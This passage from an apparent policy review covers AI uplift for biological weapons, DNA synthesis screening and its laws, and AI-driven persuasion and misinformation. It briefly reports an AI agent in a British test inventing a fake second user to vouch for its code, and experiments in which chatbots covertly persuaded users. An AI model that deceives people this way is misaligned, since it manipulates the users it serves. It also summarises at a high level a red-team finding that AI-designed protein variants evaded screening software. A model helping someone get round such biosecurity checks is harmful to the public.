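The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. The term covers everything people know how to do but find hard to write down, from holding an instrument steadily to sensing why an experiment has failed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at SecureBio, argue that the term groups basic bench skills with expert judgement, which is much harder to acquire. Expert judgement takes years to develop, but basic bench skills take weeks or months, and American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related sciences a year. They think biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of basic bench skills to keep people safe.

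The nine successes out of 153 and the preference for YouTube support the view that physical skill remains the main barrier. The internet-only group's results on one task fit that view less well. More than half of the group succeeded, although experts had expected the task to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Lack of physical skill also cannot explain why 31 people went wrong before starting any physical work.

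The opposing view is that models now coach their users, and that a trial of mid-2025 models is a poor guide to those of late 2026. This view explains why people with models got further at almost every step, and the corrected mistakes are direct evidence for it. It doesn't explain why heavier users did no better, and it is hard to reconcile with the written exercises of 2026, in which people with doctorates and much stronger models still produced plans that would fail.

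Both camps should probably worry most about judgement. Jia and colleagues accept that it is a real barrier, and the newest models still get it wrong. If a future model could reliably tell a workable plan from one that is merely plausible, these exercises would be much less reassuring, even if nobody's lab skills had improved. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would resolve much of the disagreement. Another result near 5% would be strong evidence for the physical barrier, while 25% would suggest that bad advice had been the main problem.

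Neither result would settle what happens when the user is already skilled. In the chemistry part of its June tests, Anthropic found that the model was more helpful to users with more expertise. When OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure, the gains came from repeated rounds of real experiments, which a competent person has to run. However, some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview in April thought it helped most in areas the user knew little about. One of them suspected that people simply can't see a model's errors outside their own field.

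Whether a model adds more risk by helping beginners or trained people depends on how many there are of each and how likely they already are to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 beginners each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and ten trained people each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 from the beginners and 0.1 from the trained people. A model that makes the beginners five times as likely to succeed adds 0.04, while one that doubles the trained people's chances adds 0.1. If each beginner instead started with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the beginners would be the much larger danger. Nobody knows the real figures, and no public laboratory trial has measured how much models help experts. METR thinks such trials are feasible but considerably harder than trials with beginners, since experts are difficult to recruit and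 success at new research is difficult to define.

The limited evidence about real attempts suggests that the users are skilled. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic associated the cases with "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls, but did not take them as a sign that an attack was imminent. Five cases are a tiny sample, and a company sees only what happens on its own service. In a survey published in September 2026, more than 100 national security experts were more worried about less skilled people and states, and 70% thought AI already meaningfully raised the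 risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how laboratory results would change the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, meaning one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, accidents included. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.3% at first and fell to 0.2% after they learned the result of the trial. It rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double their original estimate. Presumably they expected much of the remaining protection to come from outside the model, for example from the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on their customers' orders.

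## Biology: the barriers outside the model

Besides advice, someone who wants to start an epidemic needs biological material and somewhere to work on it, and they must avoid attention. Even if they succeed, doctors may notice the outbreak early, and vaccines or drugs may limit it. Different institutions guard these stages, and most of those institutions existed before language models.

### How synthesis screening works

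Biologists order much of the DNA they use. A researcher sends a supplier a sequence, written as letters that stand for DNA's four building blocks, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Nearly all orders are for ordinary work on medicines, crops and basic science. Synthesis screening is meant to catch orders that could be misused before anyone makes the DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis, the step where a design on a computer becomes physical material, the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

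Screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an expert at the company decides whether there is an innocent explanation, as there usually is. The company also checks who the buyer is and whether their work plausibly needs the material. A university team with a registered vaccine project may have a good reason to order a sequence when an unknown buyer does not. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also asks everyone who passes on such DNA to verify the recipient and keep a record that investigators can use later.

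Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010. By then, leading suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to common standards so that a customer refused by one company can't simply go to another. Membership is also voluntary and includes large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national rule on screening.

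Screening outside the consortium is patchy. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because most of the biggest suppliers screen and some companies may do so without advertising it.

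The funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). If a dangerous order went to a supplier at random, those figures would give roughly a 72% chance of catching it (0.8 × 0.9). But attackers don't choose at random, and one who knew which suppliers had no checks could order from them with no chance of detection. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. That is hard to do while publishing a list of approved suppliers, which honest customers need. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this conflict.

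### The law on 6 December 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to expand screening: voluntary guidance, which the United Kingdom uses; a condition on public funding, which the United States uses; and mandatory regulation, which the European Union is debating.

#### The United States

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and run every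 order of 50 or more DNA letters through software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so most of these requirements are not yet in force.

A 2024 framework had tied federal funding to screening, but it relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will test them, and researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so the university has a strong reason to monitor its purchasing.

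The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports an objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

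The largest gap is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. NIST's new duties also depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted in the same Chinese article, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time.

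Congress could close the gap for private customers. The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House also has a bipartisan bill. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

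The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). The support is partly because careful suppliers currently lose business to rivals that skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins caution that a badly written law could entrench large firms, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. They also estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to keep those customers, so a law covering the whole US market might reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

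#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. National governments would carry out the audits. The version of the proposal published by the Council of the European Union describes existing national rules as "divergent or absent".

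It is still some way from becoming law. Health ministers held their first debate on it in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported, and the European Parliament was then preparing its first-reading position. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Screening is a small part of a large package, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as mainly meant to make the biotech industry more competitive. Being in the package could help screening pass, but a dispute over another part could also delay it. New Zealand's screening requirement has stalled because it is in the same bill as contentious rules on genetic modification.

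#### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* has applied since October 2024 to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but screening is still voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, and one option was to amend existing laws so that suppliers would have to establish that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

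The cost of screening is modest and is not the main obstacle. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and notes that free screening software has made compliance cheaper. The benefits are less certain than the costs because they depend on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so the true ratio could be far higher or lower.

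### A flaw in the screening software

In 2023, a team led by Microsoft began looking for a flaw in screening software. The researchers used freely available AI protein design tools to generate variants of dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that four screening tools did not reliably detect them.

The team got past the security protocols and then fixed them (Washington Times, 2025), handling the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They told the tools' developers privately, worked with them on updates, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had begun to use the repaired versions. They withheld the most sensitive data and code, which a separate biosecurity organisation now releases only to vetted applicants.

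After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 3% would matter to anyone who could try many times. The study also provides little evidence about how dangerous the original flaw was, because the team never made the proteins, and computer predictions that a protein will work are often wrong.

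The repair also reaches only suppliers that screen orders and install the update. A DNA supplier that doesn't update puts everyone else at risk, unlike a computer owner, who mostly risks their own system. A screening tool that passed in 2025 may fail against the design software of 2027, which is a good argument for the testing that NIST is about to take on. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules tied to fixed lists of sequences could quickly become obsolete.

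NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind tool that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that a supplier could recognise where a design came from. The tool is a proof of concept, and it can only identify designs from software whose developers have chosen to use it.

### Laboratories, police and intelligence

Governments and the institutions that employ scientists oversee laboratories to prevent theft, accidents, and experiments whose danger outweighs their value. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous known pathogens must register with the federal government and submit staff for security checks, and British ones must notify the Home Office.

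The rules on risky experiments are newer. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy rests partly on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue, and that it will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting the risks. Rules that work through registration or funding are limited because inspectors may never learn of a laboratory that has neither. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents found near Las Vegas.

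Authorised laboratory staff may be able to carry out an attack without ordering DNA or getting help from a chatbot. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether the FBI was right.

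Police and intelligence services look for people who intend to make a biological weapon. Developing one is a crime in both countries, and a UN Security Council resolution requires all states to forbid it to private groups. These plans are hard to notice in time because the signs may be scattered. An AI company may see a worrying conversation, a DNA supplier an odd order, and a police force a complaint from a neighbour, and each may reasonably dismiss what it sees. A set of recommendations on The Republic of Agora (2026), a site that republishes policy analysis, calls for a unit under the US director of national intelligence to take responsibility for biological threats. Sharing more information would help, but it would also put many innocent researchers under suspicion, because legitimate work on dangerous diseases looks unusual too.

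### Why a lone attacker and a state need different barriers

*No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, October 2026) describes an August RAND report, whose lead author is Steph Guerra, that proposes nine layers of defence. The report considers only attacks at least ten times as harmful as the COVID-19 pandemic, and focuses mostly on preventing a release. The layers fall into four groups: restricting dangerous information, restricting materials, detecting misuse, and deterring people from trying.

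RAND sorts attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state nearly as scientifically advanced as the United States. The types easiest to block are often the hardest to deter, and vice versa. A lone attacker has to buy what they can't make and work somewhere they might be noticed, while a state can make its own DNA and run its own laboratories, and its police will protect the programme.

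Layered defence therefore works less well against states on their own territory than against lone attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that DNA suppliers, laboratory rules and police each independently stop half of the lone attackers who reach them. Then one in eight gets through (½ × ½ × ½). Against a state on its own territory, all three barriers fail together, so adding a fourth of the same kind would not help. This is another common-mode failure, with the government as the shared cause.

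A state, however, has cities, an economy and leaders to lose, and a contagious disease might come back across its border. A state can be deterred if it expects its victims to identify it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats attribution, or establishing who was responsible, as a form of deterrence. RAND makes a similar argument about preparedness, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). If good surveillance and fast vaccines would limit the harm from an attack, there is less reason to launch one. This reasoning seems sound for a government that weighs what it could gain and lose, but much weaker for a group that wants to end the world.

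The historical record fits this division fairly well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It never used the programme for a large-scale attack. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and intended to kill, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, judged that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, and that terrorists and lone attackers had tried repeatedly with limited success. AI could change this pattern most by helping terrorists and lone attackers, who have had the motive but not the skill. Guerra told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

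The two kinds of attacker can also overlap. A state might supply a small group and deny involvement, which would give the group better resources and make attribution harder. This would weaken both blocking and deterrence.

ScholarPeer reports that several of the nine defences work less well if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. AI companies release new leading models every few months, so governments should probably start with measures that already exist and need only wider coverage, most clearly synthesis screening.

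### Surveillance, vaccines and what AI adds

If prevention fails, the harm depends heavily on how quickly health officials respond. Suppose an outbreak starts with one infection and doubles every five days. Officials will face 64 cases if they notice it on day 30 and 256 if they notice it on day 40. A local team can trace the contacts of 64 people, but by day 40 the cases may already be spread across several cities.

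National health agencies track disease through reports from doctors and laboratories and, increasingly, wastewater tests. International rules require governments to tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may become an international emergency, but governments that delay face no penalty. U.S. states send their data to the national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) voluntarily. The recommendations on The Republic of Agora would put the CDC in charge of combining data from across the federal government.

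Automated surveillance is already in use. In the last days of 2019, HealthMap and BlueDot, two systems that scan online news, picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at about the same time as human editors at the disease-alert service ProMED. Most governments still took weeks to act, so faster detection would have helped little unless someone had been ready to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in that readiness in ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident.

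Drug researchers also use AI daily to predict the shapes of proteins and help design new ones. Owens reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important early step towards a drug. A binding protein still has to pass years of testing, and most candidates fail. Anthropic also does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, for fear of misuse.

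The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine suggests that faster design alone would save little time. Moderna settled on the design on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI model that produced the design instantly would have shortened the period from genome to authorisation by less than 1%. AI could save far more time if it helped companies plan trials, run factories or prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. An international coalition of vaccine funders aims to cut the total to 100 days, but nobody has yet done so for a new disease.

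Many of the larger gains are still proposals. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to its list of technology priorities and called on the United States to invest in AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and attribution. These ideas are plausible, and some may arrive quickly, but governments often cut this kind of work between emergencies. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

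*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND analysis that concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, and that defenders' one advantage is better access to money, equipment and knowledge. AI makes that advantage more valuable only if defenders also pay for the slow parts of defence, such as factories, trials and spare hospital beds. Gronvall supports DNA screening as one tool among many, but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would be useful whether the next pandemic is deliberate or natural.

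## Information: how false or manipulative content leads to failures of collective judgement

False or manipulative content can contribute to a disaster indirectly, by changing what people do. For example, a vaccine limits an epidemic only if people accept it, and they decide partly based on what they read and hear. Elections and financial markets also depend on large numbers of people getting the facts roughly right.

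### From a false claim to a bad decision

For false or manipulative content to cause a failure of collective judgement, someone has to produce it, and a platform or newsroom has to distribute it. People then have to notice it and believe it, and voters, investors or officials have to act on it. On 23 April 2013, a false claim went through all these steps in minutes. Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in value, then regained it within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story.

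The post was about a dozen words long, and anybody could have written it. The hackers needed the agency's account, which had a large audience and a reputation for checking facts. AI has made false content much easier to produce, especially fake photographs and video, which used to take skill, but it doesn't supply the audience or the reputation. Those still depend on platforms, newsrooms and people's habits of trust, and some of the checks there are getting weaker. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Meta and X label some AI-generated content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users.

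### How far a chatbot can change someone's mind

Researchers have measured belief more thoroughly than any other step. Two large studies came out in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

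In these experiments, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, though people often fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Extra training for persuasion also raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, so a developer can't keep this ability from others by restricting its best model.

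The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. The errors seem to come from packing in as many claims as possible, but voters may still believe them.

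*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing candidate moved by around ten points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions.

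Research in 2026 raised the estimate of how persuasive AI can be in conversation. Earlier studies in *Science* and *Nature* had mostly compared chatbots with written messages or with no persuasion at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to behaviour.

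### Why strong persuasion can have a small effect

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign's chatbot raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points among the people who talk to it. It reaches 2% of the electorate, and a third of the shift lasts until polling day. Across the whole electorate, the effect is:

10 × 0.02 × ⅓ ≈ 0.07 points

In an electorate of six million, that is about 4,000 votes. This would not change the result of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A chatbot could decide an election that close, but so could heavy rain or a confusing ballot paper, which many people blamed for the result in Florida.

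The estimate grows quickly if the chatbot reaches more people or contacts them often enough to keep the effect from fading. These figures keep the 10-point shift among those reached:

| Change in distribution | Share reached | Share of the effect that lasts | Shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | A third | 0.07 points |
| Repeated contact keeps the effect alive | 2% | All | 0.2 points |
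| A widely used assistant argues the case | 60% | A third | 2 points |
| Both | 60% | All | 6 points |

The shifts in the last two rows would be large enough to decide many national elections, but they assume that no one is trying to persuade voters the other way. If two rival campaigns reach similar voters with equally good chatbots, the shifts mostly cancel, as they do with television advertising. If a company secretly steered its own popular assistant, no rival would be in the conversation to counter it.

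Until recently, nobody had tested that case under realistic conditions. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an everyday chatbot and recruited registered voters from three states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

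The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The first shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues attribute the weak result to too few users coming across the subject. They had picked one that touches on jobs, money and AI, and expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and suggested topics on the home page, changes that a real AI company could make overnight. The share rose to 60% by the end.

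However, more openings would probably not have been enough. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw an argument, it was about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of that gap is due to timing, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg's follow-up, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would be left after a month, which is still more than twice as much. A passing remark in a conversation about rent is less persuasive than nine minutes of argument. This undermines the 60% rows in the table, because hidden persuasion could reach that many people only by being too slight to produce a 10-point shift.

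The danger would be greater if many people chose to have long political conversations with AI, for example by asking an assistant how to vote. Campaigns might also start the conversations. A Republican operative said in April that AI agents would soon phone voters and try to win them over (Axios, *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). These agents could bring up politics themselves, though voters could hang up.

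### The American elections of November 2026

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That is more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024. The multiple is so large because campaigns spent only about $50,000 in 2024, according to an estimate in Shuham (2026), *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

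Counts like these are underestimates. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers found ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, so they could easily miss a convincing ad with no label. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one study carried no disclosure.

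The money paid for showing the ads to people, which AI hasn't made cheaper. Campaigns would probably have spent much of it on conventional ads otherwise. So the rise from $50,000 to $187 million reflects a change in how campaigns make ads, and is weak evidence of whether voters heard more propaganda than before or believed more of it.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how AI-generated political ads affect votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses despite the party's enthusiasm for the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often deepfaked, won a Senate seat in Texas. He had made the fakes an issue and labelled one of his own ads "Made by humans, not AI". The fakes did not stop him from winning, but they may have lost him votes, or gained him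 some from people who disliked them. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on websites, emails and posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, before the midterm vote. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents, perhaps because lower production costs help most when a campaign has little money. More than half of the states now have laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require labels on it, but across all races, candidates in those states didn't use measurably less AI. The laws may still be working, since they cover only deceptive content and most uses of AI in campaigns are routine, such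 as redrafting an email.

### Faking agreement

A crowd of fake people can change what a voter believes everyone else thinks. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning published in *Science*, 22 researchers worry more about this than about messages that try to change what the voter thinks of a candidate. Their "swarms" are groups of AI agents that run many social media accounts, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they meet. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* calls the main danger "synthetic consensus", an illusion of widespread agreement that can shift opinions and norms.

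Suppose 30 residents are discussing a new vaccination clinic on a neighbourhood forum, and 24 of them favour it. If somebody adds 40 fictitious residents who oppose it, a newcomer sees 46 opponents among 70 people. Even if the fictitious residents argue badly, the newcomer may assume that so many neighbours have a good reason to object, and some of the 24 may stop posting because they feel outnumbered. An AI agent has already done this on a very small scale, in the British test where it invented a second user to vouch for its code.

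Older fake accounts tended to post the same text, which made them fairly easy to group together and remove. Accounts that write in their own voices and post about everyday topics are harder to find. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for statistically unlikely agreement between accounts, and to reduce the rewards for fake engagement. But real campaigners also coordinate, share slogans and turn up all at once, so a platform that looked for agreement too aggressively would silence genuine protest.

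The *Science* article describes a threat and how it might work. It doesn't measure how many such swarms exist or what they have achieved, and a swarm still needs real people to read its posts. But the arithmetic of the worked example doesn't apply in one respect, because once real people start to repeat a swarm's view, they spread it for free, and their friends have good reason to trust them.

### Are the fears overstated?

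Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI misinformation did not have the predicted effect on the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Their earlier commentary with the psychologist Hugo Mercier, *Misinformation reloaded*, responds to the main fears about AI misinformation. AI can increase the quantity of false content, but there was already more than anybody could read, and demand limits how much people consume. That demand comes mostly from a small group who already distrust mainstream news. AI can also improve the quality of false content, but crude fakes already worked on people who wanted to believe them. Finally, AI can personalise messages, but there is little evidence that this makes them much more persuasive.

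The later evidence supports much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little, and many fakes appeared during the American midterms without an obvious effect on the result. The argument about quality is probably the weakest part, because conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. Chatbots therefore offer propagandists a means of persuasion that better-looking fakes do not.

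The argument about demand is also weaker outside the setting it came from. People have to seek out a conspiracy website, or at least keep scrolling through it, but they can encounter a swarm in their neighbourhood forum without looking for it. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant about a rash or a mortgage isn't looking for political opinions. Velez and colleagues' result suggests that hidden persuasion through an assistant is weak so far. Fears about AI campaign ads seem overstated, but the question of swarms remains open because no comparable field experiment on them has appeared.

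Simon and Altay mainly address whether false content changes votes, but people who believe hardly any fakes may still trust less of what is true. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt real material. A politician caught on video could then call the recording a fake. Alarm about AI can cause some of this distrust even without AI-generated content. In a March 2026 Marist University survey quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

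### When people get their facts from a few AI systems

AI systems can also mislead people without anyone intending it. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the assistants "routinely" misrepresented news content, whatever the language or country. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

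One answer in five had a major inaccuracy, though readers often take the 45% to mean that nearly half were false. That would still be a terrible record for a newspaper. The 45% includes faults such as missing attribution, which a broadcaster is more likely than most users to mind, and the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for an audience. Results had improved somewhat since a BBC test earlier that year, and current models are considerably better than those of 2025 at most things, so today's error rate may well be lower.

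NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found the opposite trend in a different kind of audit. It regularly tests whether ten leading chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers repeating these claims rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Some of NewsGuard's questions imitate people who want to spread the falsehood, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The two changes are probably connected, because as chatbots became more willing to answer questions about breaking news, they had to rely on whatever was online, and much of that is wrong in the first hours of a crisis.

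In 2025 only 7% of people who followed the news online used AI assistants for it, though 15% of those under 25 did. As the share grows, it matters whether people make the same errors, as well as how many they make. Suppose five officials separately check a report of poisoned tap water, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five ask the same assistant and get the same answer, they will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make them more confident. The same kind of common-mode failure occurs when a second copy of a model checks an invoice and overlooks the same decimal point as the first.

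A shared system can also change for everybody at once. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Users noticed immediately because the claims were so out of place. Errors in answers to users' actual questions would have been much harder to spot.

The same concentration can also help. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If most people consulted a few assistants and those assistants were careful, a false rumour might do less harm than if everyone relied on neighbours and social media. That depends on how the assistants perform when the facts are still unclear, which neither audit was designed to measure.

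### Information in an emergency

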